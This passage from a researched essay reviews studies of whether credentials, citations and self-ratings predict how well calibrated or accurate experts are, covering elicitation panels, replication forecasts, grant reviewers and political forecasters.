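Four questions are also far too few to identify which experts are well calibrated. Among the 93 experts who answered all four, the number of outcomes that fell within an expert's intervals had a standard deviation of 1.17. If every expert had the same chance of capturing each outcome, and the outcomes were unrelated, luck alone would produce about 1.0. Most of the variation could therefore be chance.

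### Schoolteachers and doctors

If prestige brought good calibration, panels from prestigious professions should score better than others on questions from their own fields. Sparks, Aspinall and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison in *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, while studying COVID-19 in English primary schools. They asked headteachers, deputy heads and other senior staff how many close contacts children and staff had each day.

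Twenty-seven teachers completed the seven seed questions. Sparks and colleagues compared the teachers' calibration scores with those of 27 medical experts who had answered different questions about childhood diseases. The two sets of scores covered a similar range. Fewer teachers than medical experts had extremely low scores, but the medical experts generally gave narrower intervals.

Sparks and colleagues conclude that the teachers collectively did as well as many other groups of experts. That is fair compared with the medical panel, but the teachers did not do well in absolute terms. Only 3 of the 27 (11%) scored above 0.05, compared with about a quarter of the experts in earlier panels. The teachers' median score was about 0.009.

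The comparison with the doctors also depends on how many questions each panel answered. The statistic behind the calibration score is proportional to the number of seed questions, so the same proportion of misses gives a lower score on a longer test. For example, a teacher who answers seven questions and has 2, 2, 1 and 2 true values in her four bins scores 0.020. If she answered 14 questions and had twice as many true values in each bin, she would score 0.0002. If the doctors answered more than seven questions, their scores would be lower for this reason alone.

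The teachers' forecasts show that poorly calibrated individuals can still produce a good group estimate. Before English primary schools partly reopened on 1 June 2020, the panel's combined median forecast was that 34.5% of eligible pupils would return that day. The national figure was 34.4%. Some teachers had already surveyed parents, which would have helped.

Sparks and colleagues write that professional standing does not identify who is both well calibrated and informative, and that only testing does. Their panel can't show this, because nearly everyone on it held a senior position and the researchers did not compare the scores with rank or experience.

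### Foodborne disease in the United States and Africa

Two studies of foodborne disease used the classical model with experts who all had strong credentials but got very different results. Beshearse, Bruce and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways*, asked 48 American experts how people catch 33 pathogens. Sapp, Amaya and colleagues (2022), in *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, ran similar panels in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Rwanda to find out which foods caused disease.

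Beshearse and colleagues started with a list of 182 people identified by their publications, experience, expertise or participation in earlier studies. Those who applied sent in a CV and rated their knowledge of each pathogen. Beshearse and colleagues used publication records to assign people to pathogens, but not to decide who was eligible, because that could have excluded qualified people who seldom publish.

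The African experts had impressive credentials too. All 12 panel members in Burkina Faso had a PhD, as did 8 of the 11 in Ethiopia and 7 of the 9 in Rwanda, and most worked at universities. Some served on more than one panel, so 27 people filled the 32 places. None of the 27 had a calibration score above 0.05. Their intervals were narrow and missed the true value too often.

In an analysis of 322 earlier experts, 27% passed. If each of these 27 people had had the same chance of passing, and their results were independent, all of them would fail about one time in 5,000. Their results were not independent, because they all answered the same ten questions, and a few surprising answers could have lowered everyone's score. Even so, the result is unusually poor. Sapp and colleagues contrast it with the American study, in which they say a large proportion of the experts were individually well calibrated,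 though they give no figure.

Sapp and colleagues say an important difference between the panels was how they met. The English teachers in the table also took part remotely.

| Panel | People | Seed questions | Setting | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48 | 14 | Two-day workshop in person | Webinar on definitions, then a two-hour session on probability and uncertainty |
| Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Rwanda | 27 | 10 | Video interviews of 60–90 minutes | Background document, training video and a discussion of uncertainty |
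| English schoolteachers | 27 | 7 | Email | Video briefing, with a recording for those who missed it |

The workshop plausibly helped. A facilitator in the room can notice when someone has misunderstood what a 5% quantile is, and experts who have set aside two days may think harder than those fitting an interview into a working afternoon. The length of the test can't explain the American advantage, because a longer test is harder for a badly calibrated person to pass.

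But the panels' seed questions also differed. The American questions covered disease surveillance, exposure to pathogens and food consumption, including what people in the United States eat. The African questions were deliberately not about the three countries in the study. They asked, for example, about the total number of Ebola cases in the West African epidemic, child deaths from diarrhoea in Mali and how much animal protein people in Uganda consumed. A specialist in the safety of Rwandan milk could know little about any of these.

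Sapp and colleagues expected experts to give wider intervals where they knew less, as a well-calibrated person would. But people find it harder to judge the limits of their knowledge on unfamiliar questions, because they have little experience to guide them. The African panels may therefore have scored worse because of the questions rather than the video calls.

Three of the teachers passed with only a video briefing and no workshop, which suggests that good calibration is possible without meeting in person. But the difference between 3 of 27 and 0 of 27 could easily be chance, and the teachers' test was easier to pass because it was shorter. To separate the effects of format and training from those of the people and questions, researchers would need to randomly assign similar experts to different procedures and give them the same questions.

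Neither foodborne-disease study compared eminent panel members with less eminent ones, so they can't show that credentials are irrelevant. Sapp and colleagues write that the ability to judge uncertainty does not appear to be associated with years of experience or knowledge of the subject, but they cite only Burgman and colleagues' paper for this, which measured accuracy.

The second round of the reef study shows the effect of procedure more directly, because the same people answered the same questions twice. Of the 45 participants who changed their intervals after seeing and discussing other people's answers, 25 became better calibrated, typically by one question in 13, while 12 stayed the same and 8 became worse. The median hit rate of the groups' averaged intervals rose from 69% to 77%. Eighteen people withdrew between the rounds, but Hemming and colleagues found that they had performed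 no differently from the others in the first round, so their departure probably does not explain the gain.

No group revised its answers without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions again. The typical gain was smaller than the two-question gap between published and unpublished participants, but unlike that gap, it came from something the organisers did after choosing the panel.

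## What happens when citations or self-ratings set experts' weights

After a panel has answered, the organiser has to decide how much each answer should count. If reputation predicts good judgement, giving more weight to experts with stronger reputations should produce a better combined answer than equal weighting. Researchers can test this on past panels that answered seed questions.

Suppose three meteorologists are asked how likely it is that the concentration of a leaked gas in a village will stay below a given level. They answer 20%, 40% and 90%. Equal weighting gives 50%. If colleagues on the panel have cited the first meteorologist in six papers, the second in three and the third in one, the citation weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the combined probability is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 90 = 33%. The analyst repeats this for every possible level to get a complete distribution, and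 can score its quantiles on the seed questions as if they came from one more expert.

### Citation weights on seven nuclear-risk panels

Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, ran this test on expert judgements held at Delft University of Technology. The judgements came from a European and American study of the consequences of nuclear accidents, including how radioactive material spreads through the air, enters food and harms people. Seven panels of four to eight experts had answered between 8 and 55 seed questions each. The organisers had chosen internationally reputed experts, taking into account their publications, recommendations and experience of earlier studies. The test therefore measures whether differences in standing matter among people who are all eminent.

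An expert's weight, which Cooke and colleagues call a social network weight, depended on how many papers by other panel members cited her. A paper that cited several of her works counted once, and a paper written by two panel members counted twice. Self-citations did not count because they usually outnumbered citations from the rest of the panel. These weights combine publication record with status, since the citations come from peers. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the weights favour older scientists.

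The table gives the scores of the combined answers. The last two columns multiply calibration by informativeness.

| Panel | Calibration, citation weights | Calibration, equal weights | Calibration, performance weights | Product, citation weights | Product, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 0.002 | 0.092 | 0.39 | 0.0005 | 0.015 |
| Internal radiation dose | 0.071 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.043 | 0.058 |
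| Soil and plants | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Farm animals | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Wet deposition | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.26 | 0.089 | 0.002 |
| Dry deposition | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.66 | 0.061 | 0.0003 |
| Dispersion in air | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.064 |

Citation weights beat equal weights on five of the seven panels when measured by the product. Cooke and colleagues count four in their text, probably because they exclude the soil and plant panel, where citation weights were slightly ahead but every method failed.

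Citation weights improved calibration on three of the seven panels, made no difference on two and worsened it on two. They raised informativeness on six, but unequal weights tend to do that no matter which experts get the most weight, because the combined distribution then relies on fewer opinions and is usually narrower. On the farm animal panel, the whole advantage came from informativeness, so it is not evidence that the much-cited experts were better calibrated.

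Some of the differences in calibration were large. On both deposition questions (how fast material settles on the ground, with and without rain), the equally weighted answer would fail at the conventional 5% level, while the citation-weighted answer would pass comfortably. On early health effects, however, equal weighting scored acceptably and citation weighting very poorly, which is why Cooke and colleagues warn that the statistical accuracy of citation-weighted answers is sometimes unacceptably low.

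Five wins out of seven is also weak evidence. If citation weights were as likely to lose as to win, they would still win at least five of seven comparisons about 23% of the time. The two deposition results are probably not independent, because Cooke and colleagues list wet and dry deposition as one panel of eight people.

Performance weights had the best calibration on every panel, but some of this lead arose because the analysts tuned and scored them on the same seed questions. Citation weights did not depend on the experts' answers, so comparing them with equal weights is fair.

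### Were the most-cited experts better calibrated?

Cooke and colleagues also published each expert's citation weight and calibration score. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, uses these figures to test whether the two are related. It ranks the members of each panel by citations and by calibration, then correlates the two rankings.

| Panel | Experts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
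| Dispersion in air | 8 | 0.95 |
| Farm animals | 7 | 0.50 |
| Dry deposition | 8 | 0.36 |
| Early health effects | 7 | 0.14 |
| Internal radiation dose | 6 | 0.14 |
| Soil and plants | 4 | 0.11 |
| Wet deposition | 7 | −0.41 |

Six of the seven correlations are positive. The average, with each panel weighted by its number of experts minus one, is 0.29. If citations were unrelated to calibration and the panels were independent, an average at least this far from zero would occur about 7% of the time. Without the dispersion panel, the average falls to 0.15.

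This is the strongest evidence so far that reputation somewhat predicts calibration. The McBride and reef studies found no relation between number of publications and calibration, but citations from fellow specialists may be a better marker than a count of papers. The relation is still too weak and erratic to rely on for any one panel. On the dispersion panel, the most-cited expert had the best calibration score and the three experts without citations had the three worst. On the internal dose panel, the most-cited expert had the worst score of the six, and the second most-cited had the best.

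In the wet deposition panel, citation weights greatly improved the combined answer even though the best-calibrated expert received no weight. A combined distribution can be well calibrated when its members are not, for example if their narrow intervals miss in different directions and together cover a wide range. A better combined answer is therefore only indirect evidence that the most heavily weighted experts were better judges.

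Cooke and colleagues also tried removing everyone without citations from four of the panels, much as an organiser does by inviting only well-known people. With equal weighting, this improved the results on wet deposition but worsened them on dispersion and early health effects. The early health effects panel had only one expert without citations, and that expert had the panel's highest product of calibration and informativeness. Removing them cut the calibration score of the performance-weighted answer from 0.39 to 0.02. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their data do not support using citations to nominate experts.

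### RAND's experiments with self-ratings

Experts can rate their own knowledge separately for each question, whereas their citation counts stay much the same. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, took an early interest in such self-ratings while developing the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. In *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964) used members' ratings of their own competence to compute a group's consensus.

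Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reported a larger series of experiments. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered questions they did not know the answers to but could have looked up in an almanac, such as how many people in Texas voted for Kennedy in 1960. In several experiments they also rated their confidence or competence, generally from 1 to 5. Dalkey expected the people with the highest ratings to form a more accurate subgroup, but they did not in any of the experiments. The correlation between self-ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups.

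The ratings were more useful when Dalkey averaged them over everyone who answered a question. Groups with higher average ratings on a question tended to give more accurate answers to it. Separate groups also tended to feel confident about the same questions. Over a set of 20 questions, the correlation between two groups' average ratings ranged from 0.60 to 0.95, with a mean of 0.81. Dalkey pointed out that the ratings must therefore have reflected something about the questions as well as differences in self-assurance between people.

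*Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) repeated the exercise with forecasts. Dalkey and Brown asked 151 students, in eight groups, to predict economic, demographic and political figures up to about six months ahead, and to rate themselves on each question before answering it. They measured a group's error as the absolute value of ln(median/truth), so a median of half or twice the true value has an error of 0.69. The average self-rating correlated with this error at −0.60 for the forecasts and −0.46 for earlier almanac questions.

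An organiser can get much of the information in self-ratings from how much the answers disagree. For the forecasts, the standard deviation of a group's answers correlated with its error at 0.63, and adding self-ratings raised the correlation only to 0.67. Self-ratings added more on the almanac questions, raising the correlation from 0.39 to 0.49.

Later RAND work seems to have found more support for picking people by self-rating. CCBS's *Group Judgment Technology*, a research plan for a project that Dalkey led, lists choosing subgroups by self-rating among the changes that had improved accuracy much more than anonymous feedback had. It also describes the correlation between accuracy and self-rated competence on a given question as small but statistically significant. The plan gives no figures for either claim, so they are hard to compare with the failures that Dalkey reported in 1969.

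Larréché and Moinpour (1983) compared self-ratings with an outside measure of expertise, using a marketing problem whose true values they knew. Experts identified by the outside measure were likely to give better estimates, but those identified by their own confidence or by group agreement were not. This fits the results of the Burgman workshops, where self-ratings and peer ratings matched closely and neither was much of a guide to accuracy.

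The RAND and marketing results concern accuracy, not calibration.

### Self-ratings on 166 geopolitical questions

Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) looked at confidence in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, using forecasts by 2,365 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, on 166 yes-or-no questions about world events. One question was whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify an expansion of the European bailout fund by a certain date. Forecasters rated their expertise on each question they answered, from 1 ("not at all expert") to 5 ("extremely expert"). About 2% of the ratings were 5s, and more than half were 1s or 2s.

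The model of Satopää and colleagues first estimates a well-calibrated probability for the event from everyone's forecasts. It then assumes that forecasters at self-rating level j report, on average,

log-odds of the forecast = b_j × log-odds of the calibrated probability.

A level is overconfident if its b_j is above 1 and underconfident if its b_j is between 0 and 1. For example, if the calibrated probability is 80%, the odds are 4 to 1. A b_j of 0.5 halves the log-odds, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the forecast becomes 67%.

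People at all five self-rating levels were underconfident, but less so as their self-ratings rose. The model gave a probability of almost 1 that those at level 5 were the least underconfident. The probability that underconfidence fell at every step was 0.87, because levels 1 and 2 were almost indistinguishable. It rose to almost 1 when Satopää and colleagues merged those two levels. They suggest that people are poor at judging how little they know about an unfamiliar subject.

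Satopää and colleagues warn against applying this result to individuals, so it should not be read as showing that self-declared experts are better calibrated. The forecasters were very well calibrated on the whole, and the average of calibrated people's forecasts can still be underconfident.

Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two forecasters have independent evidence that justifies a 70% forecast from each. Both correctly say 70%, so their average is also 70%. But someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the odds, (7/3) × (7/3) ≈ 5.4 to 1, and say 84%. Measured against 84%, each forecaster has a b of 0.5, even though neither made a mistake.

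Forecasters with more of the available evidence have a b closer to 1. The trend across the five levels may therefore show that people who rated themselves higher on a question knew more about it, as Satopää and colleagues explain. It does not show that their stated probabilities matched the facts better.

The full model also forecast better than a simpler one that ignored self-ratings, with an average Brier score of 0.096 against 0.100. But only the full model corrected the whole crowd's underconfidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting by self-rating.

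### Why it helps to ask about one question at a time

A self-rating depends on both how much a person knows and how readily she gives herself high marks. Suppose two economists know the same amount, but one is bold and the other modest. The bold one rates herself 5 on a question about interest rates, which both have studied, and 3 on a question about an election, which neither has. The modest one rates herself 3 and 1 on the same questions.

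Anyone who chooses between the economists by their ratings will always choose the bold one and gain nothing. But each economist rates herself two points higher on interest rates than on the election. This difference correctly shows which subject she knows better, because her boldness or modesty affects both ratings equally. Averaging the two economists' ratings for each subject also works, giving 4 for interest rates and 2 for the election.

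When experts answer a general question such as "how expert are you in economics?", nobody can tell how much of the self-rating reflects knowledge and how much reflects boldness, because there is no second rating to compare it with. The rating also averages over the whole field, so an economist who deserves a high mark overall may know nothing about the quantity the panel has to estimate.

This would explain why Dalkey's averages worked when his selected subgroups did not. It also suggests using self-ratings mainly to find the questions on which a panel's answers need the most caution, and perhaps to vary each expert's weight from one question to the next. But participants on the Great Barrier Reef panel rated themselves separately on five subjects, and even those narrower ratings barely predicted their errors.

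## Researchers forecasting the results of studies

Studies that ask academics to forecast the results of experiments, replications or funded projects provide much larger tests of reputation. Some have hundreds of participants, and their organisers can look up publication records instead of relying on self-reports. But most score accuracy, not calibration, so they provide only indirect evidence about calibration.

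### Predicting how hard people will work

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, ran the most detailed of these tests. They first paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring one point for each alternation. They randomly assigned the workers to 18 versions of the task, called treatments, which differed in essentially one paragraph of the instructions. They paid some groups by the point, offered others a donation to charity or a small chance of a larger payment, and just asked others to try hard. About 550 workers did each treatment, so the average scores were precise.

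They then asked academics to predict the average score in 15 of the treatments. The academics could see the results of the other three: 1,521 points with no payment for performance, 2,029 with 1 cent per 100 points and 2,175 with 10 cents per 100 points. Five randomly chosen forecasters would receive up to $1,000 each, with a deduction for their squared errors. DellaVigna and Pope didn't look at the other 15 results until the academics had answered, so that they couldn't leak them.

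DellaVigna and Pope invited 314 researchers, mostly behavioural economists and psychologists, and 208 gave complete forecasts. The forecasts were off by 169 points on average, compared with an average score of 1,941. DellaVigna and Pope took each researcher's rank and publications from CVs and citations from Google Scholar, then used regressions to estimate how the error varied with each of these. A positive number in the table means a larger error.

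| Marker | Difference in error (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Associate professor, compared with assistant professor | +23.9 | 11.4 |
| Full professor, compared with assistant professor | +16.0 | 8.6 |
| PhD student, compared with assistant professor | +8.4 | 8.5 |
| Ten times as many citations | +10.0 | 4.4 |
| Psychologist, compared with behavioural economist | +22.5 | 11.5 |
| Has written a paper on the treatment's topic | +8.6 | 8.4 |
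| Has written a highly influential paper on the topic | −16.0 | 24.4 |
| Has used the same online workforce in research | +6.1 | 8.3 |

Senior and highly cited experts were, if anything, less accurate. The citation result implies a correlation of about −0.16 between accuracy and the logarithm of citations. This is nearly as strong as the pooled correlation of 0.19 between accuracy and peer ratings in the Burgman workshops, but in the opposite direction.

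But rank and citations are correlated, and neither is statistically significant when both are in a regression with field. The difference falls to 7.0 points for full professors and to 5.7 for ten times as many citations. The data don't show that fame makes people worse forecasters, but they limit how much it could help. The 95% interval for ten times as many citations runs from an error 20 points larger to one 9 points smaller, and 9 points is only about 5% of the average error.

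The comparison by topic is the cleanest because it compares each expert's forecasts on topics she had published on with her forecasts on other topics. For example, a researcher who had published on delayed rewards but not on charitable giving counted as a specialist only for the treatments with delayed pay. DellaVigna and Pope could rule out that having published on a topic reduced the error by more than about 8 points.

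DellaVigna and Pope found little evidence that prominent researchers did worse because they were busy and hurried through the survey. High-ranking and highly cited experts didn't seem to answer faster or less carefully, and experts who spent longer on the survey or opened the practice task were no more accurate. Selection could also have affected the results, since full professors made up 55% of the people invited but only 45% of those who finished.

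A more serious limitation is that all 15 forecasts were about the same key-pressing task. With 208 experts, the study can estimate quite precisely how the markers relate to accuracy on this task, but it can't show whether the experts who did better here would also do better on a question about pensions or schooling.

The number of experts asked mattered more than their rank. Averaging the forecasts of five randomly chosen experts cut the error from 169 points to 114, and averaging twenty cut it to 99. Both reductions are much larger than the 16-point difference between full and assistant professors.

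### What the experts expected

After making their forecasts, the experts estimated how many of the 15 forecasts would fall within 100 points of the actual result, both for themselves and for other groups. They expected the 15 most-cited participants to do better than the rest and PhD students to do clearly worse. The most-cited participants actually did slightly worse, and the PhD students did about as well as the experts. The experts thus believed something like the social expectation hypothesis about their own profession, but were wrong for this task.

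The closest thing in the study to a measure of calibration is the forecasters' estimates of how many of their own forecasts would be right. On average they expected 5.8 and got about 6, so as a group they were not overconfident.

But an expert's confidence barely predicted their accuracy. If the experts had been well calibrated individually, each additional forecast they expected to get right, out of 15, would have gone with a hit rate about 6.7 percentage points higher. The actual increase was 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.4. It was 0.7 points among students and 0.9 among online workers, better but still far too low. DellaVigna and Pope didn't report whether the match between expected and actual hits varied with rank or citations, so we can't tell from the study whether eminent economists judge their own accuracy better than others do.

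### Why the experts' advantage depended on the score

DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from PhD students in economics, undergraduates, MBA students and online workers who had not taken part in the original experiment. They scored everyone on absolute error and on rank correlation, which measures how well a forecaster put the 15 treatments in order.

| Group | People | Average individual error | Average individual rank correlation | Rank correlation of the group's average forecast |
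|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 208 | 169 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| PhD students | 147 | 171 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | 188 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 160 | 198 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 762 | 272 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The experts were no better than the online workers at ordering the treatments, but their errors were much smaller because many online workers underestimated everyone's scores. A quarter of the online workers gave forecasts that averaged at least 200 points below the true average, which almost no expert did.

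Suppose three treatments produce scores of 1,600, 1,900 and 2,100. A worker who predicts 1,300, 1,600 and 1,800 is off by 300 points each time but ranks the treatments correctly. An expert who predicts 1,650, 2,050 and 2,000 is off by only 100 points on average but reverses the order of the last two.

A manager who only wants to know which incentive works best could rely on the worker, but someone who needs a number, or an interval around it, would do better with the expert. The true result would be above every one of the worker's intervals unless they extended at least 300 points above her guesses. The British public had the same difficulty with COVID-19 infections.

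### One trial forecast as a test

One of the 15 treatments paid 4 cents per 100 points. Forecasters could estimate its result well from the results they had already seen for 1 cent and 10 cents, so DellaVigna and Pope used it as a test of ability. Experts whose forecasts for this treatment were 100 points closer to the actual result had errors about 10 points smaller on the other treatments. The difference was 24 points for students and 31 for online workers.

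They then used the test, along with confidence, time spent and (for experts) rank and field, to pick the most promising fifth of each group. This reduced the average error from 272 points to 184 among online workers, and from 189 to 150 among students, including PhD students. The selected students' error was well below the experts' 175 on the same treatments. Picking the most promising experts reduced their error only to 173.

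The test probably worked less well for experts because they differed less from one another. The standard deviation of their individual errors was 56 points, compared with 145 among online workers, so an expert who did well on one question was often just lucky. DellaVigna and Pope reported a correlation of 0.09 between an expert's errors on two treatments, compared with 0.29 for non-experts.

An organiser who wants to use a test to choose between experts needs more than one or two questions. If a correlation of 0.09 is typical of any two treatments, an expert's error on one trial forecast would correlate at about 0.23 with her average error on 14 others. With ten trial forecasts, her average error would correlate at about 0.54 with her average error on the 14 others.

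### Cancer researchers and failed replications

A study of cancer researchers found the opposite relation between publication record and performance. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts and 58 graduate students and postdocs to forecast the results of attempts to repeat six prominent experiments on mice. Participants gave the probability that each replication would find a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and the probability that the effect would be at least as large as the original.

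Five of the replications had reported results by the time of the analysis, and none found a significant result or an effect as large as the original. The experts had on average given the first outcome a 75% chance and the second a 50% chance. Their average Brier score was 0.55 for significance and 0.26 for effect size, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Experts with a higher h-index gave lower probabilities of a significant result (a correlation of −0.18) and so had better scores. Those with a high h-index had an average Brier score of 0.17 on effect sizes, clearly better than guessing 50%.

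This study comes closer to measuring calibration than the key-pressing experiment does. When every outcome is the same, the refinement term that Foster and Hart describe is zero, so the Brier score equals its calibration term. Strictly speaking, a higher h-index went with better calibration on these five studies.

Because all five replications failed, the score measured only pessimism. A person who put every replication at 20% scored 0.04 and one who put every replication at 75% scored 0.56, whatever their reasons. If all five had succeeded, the first person would have scored 0.64 and the second 0.06, and the researchers with a high h-index would have come out worse. They may have been more pessimistic because they knew more about how often results in their field fail to hold up, which would be real expertise. But the five failures don't show whether they had this knowledge or were just more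 pessimistic by temperament. Benjamin and colleagues ask for a repeat with more experiments before anyone draws conclusions about forecasting skill.

The same caution applies to their other comparisons. Women did worse than men because their forecasts were about 8 percentage points more optimistic, but women were better calibrated on the Great Barrier Reef panel. More confident experts also scored worse, with a correlation of 0.36 between confidence and the Brier score on the question about significance.

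Closeness to the topic seemed to make the experts more optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues recruited people who had cited one of the original studies or written similar papers, so the team knew which study each person was closest to. Experts gave a probability of at least 75% in 63% of their forecasts about that study, and in 51% of their forecasts about the others. Their Brier scores for significance were 0.61 for the closest study and 0.52 for the others, although the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero.

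*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that the people closest to a trial, those who run it, also expect too much. They forecast whether a trial would reach its primary outcome, recruit enough patients and close on time. But investigators also have a stake in their own trials, so their optimism doesn't come only from knowing the subject.

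### Beginners and experienced assessors

In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) compared people with different amounts of research experience on questions with mixed outcomes. They used repliCATS, a version of the IDEA protocol in which people estimate the probability that a claim will replicate, discuss it in a group, and then estimate again. In an earlier validation study, this process classified 84% of claims correctly, according to *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*.

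The 98 experienced participants averaged 8 publications each, while the 88 beginners had almost none. The experienced group also did much better on a quiz about statistics and replication research. But more than half of the experienced group were graduate students and only five described themselves as senior, so the study mainly compares graduate students and early-career researchers with undergraduates and provides little evidence about eminence.

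Other teams ran replications of 29 of the claims with large enough samples, and 19 succeeded. Marcoci and colleagues had predicted that the experienced group would be more accurate. Their main score was 1 minus the gap between a person's estimate and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The experienced participants scored 0.57 both before and after discussion, while the beginners went from 0.56 to 0.58. After discussion, 69% of the beginners' estimates were on the right side of 50%, compared with 61% of the experienced participants' estimates. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons, and the groups' pooled estimates showed almost no difference.

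Neither score is suitable for judging calibration. Someone who said 100% for every claim would have scored about 0.66 on the main measure and been on the right side of 50% for 66% of the claims. Someone who said 66% every time would have matched the overall success rate but scored only 0.55, so the main measure rewards exaggeration. The beginners gave higher probabilities than the experienced group, so they may have classified more claims correctly just because most of the replications succeeded. Pessimists did better in the cancer study for a similar reason, since every replication in it failed.

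Comparing the average estimate with the overall success rate of 66% gives a rough check on calibration. After discussion, the experienced participants averaged 65% and the beginners 69%, both well within the range that chance allows with 29 claims. Neither group was good at telling the successes from the failures. The correlation between estimate and outcome was 0.25 for the experienced group and 0.18 for the beginners, and neither was significant. The starting prices in a separate prediction market, based only on the original studies' p-values, classified 76% of the claims correctly.

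The experienced group agreed more with other informed forecasters than the beginners did. Across all 100 claims in the project, the experienced group's estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the final prices in the prediction market, compared with 0.35 for the beginners' estimates. An organiser who judged people by whether they agreed with other experts would have preferred the experienced group, although it was no more accurate on the claims with known outcomes.

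### Grant reviewers and their own subjects

Reviewers of research proposals judge technical work that outsiders may not understand, so knowledge of the topic should help them more than it helped DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, examined 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals submitted to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, between 2012 and 2018. They used a language model to measure how similar each proposal's title and summary were to the reviewer's earlier publications. For funded proposals, they counted publications, citations and online attention over at least five years.

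Overall, reviewers' scores were at best weak predictors of these outcomes. Scores from reviewers who knew the topic well strongly predicted every measure, but scores from reviewers with average or little knowledge of it did not. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions than their colleagues, but their scores predicted success no better.

The reviewers close to the topic also made larger errors. Franzoni and colleagues compared the rank implied by each score with the proposal's eventual rank. These reviewers were accurate when they disliked a proposal but far too optimistic when they liked one. For example, a specialist might put three proposals in the right order but place them at the 80th, 90th and 99th percentiles when they end up at the 40th, 50th and 60th.

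This is the reverse of the key-pressing experiment, where experts made smaller errors than outsiders but were no better at ranking the results. A funder who knew how much these reviewers exaggerate could correct for it, just as one could correct the forecasts of Foster and Hart's forecaster, who says 75% before every wet day.

The foundation assigned reviewers partly by expertise and observed outcomes only for the proposals it funded, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Franzoni and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between reviewers and used each reviewer's workload to model how proposals came to be funded. The workload correction works only if workload affects the funding decision but is unrelated to how good the research turns out to be. The scores were also recommendations, not forecasts of citations. A reviewer may knowingly give a mediocre proposal a high score to promote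 her own field, and that score wouldn't be a sign of poor calibration.

Both the grant reviewers and the cancer researchers were too optimistic about work close to their own. This seems to me the most useful warning in these studies for anyone choosing a panel. A specialist may be the only person who can judge which of two proposals is better, but still need someone from outside the field to tell her how often such projects succeed.

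The table lists the main comparisons. "Better" and "worse" describe people with more of the marker.

| Study | Marker | Sample | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Pope | Academic rank | 208 experts, 15 treatments | Absolute error | Slightly worse; unclear after adjusting for citations and field |
| DellaVigna and Pope | Citations | 208 experts, 15 treatments | Absolute error | Slightly worse; unclear after adjusting for rank and field |
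| DellaVigna and Pope | Paper on the topic | 208 experts, 15 treatments | Absolute error | No clear difference |
| Benjamin and colleagues | h-index | 138 experts, 5 failed replications | Brier score | Better, through greater pessimism |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Closeness to the topic | 138 experts, 5 failed replications | Brier score | Possibly worse |
| Marcoci and colleagues | Research experience | 98 experienced people and 88 beginners, 29 claims | Gap between estimate and outcome | No clear difference |
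| Marcoci and colleagues | Research experience | 98 experienced people and 88 beginners, 29 claims | Right side of 50% | No clear difference before discussion, worse after it |
| Franzoni and colleagues | Closeness to the topic | 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals | Relation between score and later success | Better |
| Franzoni and colleagues | Closeness to the topic | 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals | Error in predicted rank | Worse, because of overestimates |
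| Franzoni and colleagues | Papers in *Science* or *Nature* | 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals | Relation between score and later success | No improvement |

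## Track records of professional forecasters

Most of the academics who predicted the results of experiments and replications did so once, as volunteers. Political experts, intelligence analysts and stock-market analysts judge uncertain events as part of their job, and researchers have scored their forecasts over several years. Any benefit of seniority or fame should be easier to detect in these records than in a test of ten questions.

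### Tetlock's political experts

For almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to predict political and economic events, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's summary of the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, each expert rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, and the ratings were supposed to add up to 10. One question might ask whether a country's GDP would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. An expert who answered 2, 7 and 1 was giving the middle outcome a 70% chance.

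According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism made 82,361 predictions. They were overconfident at both ends of the scale. About 15% of the events they said had little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not.

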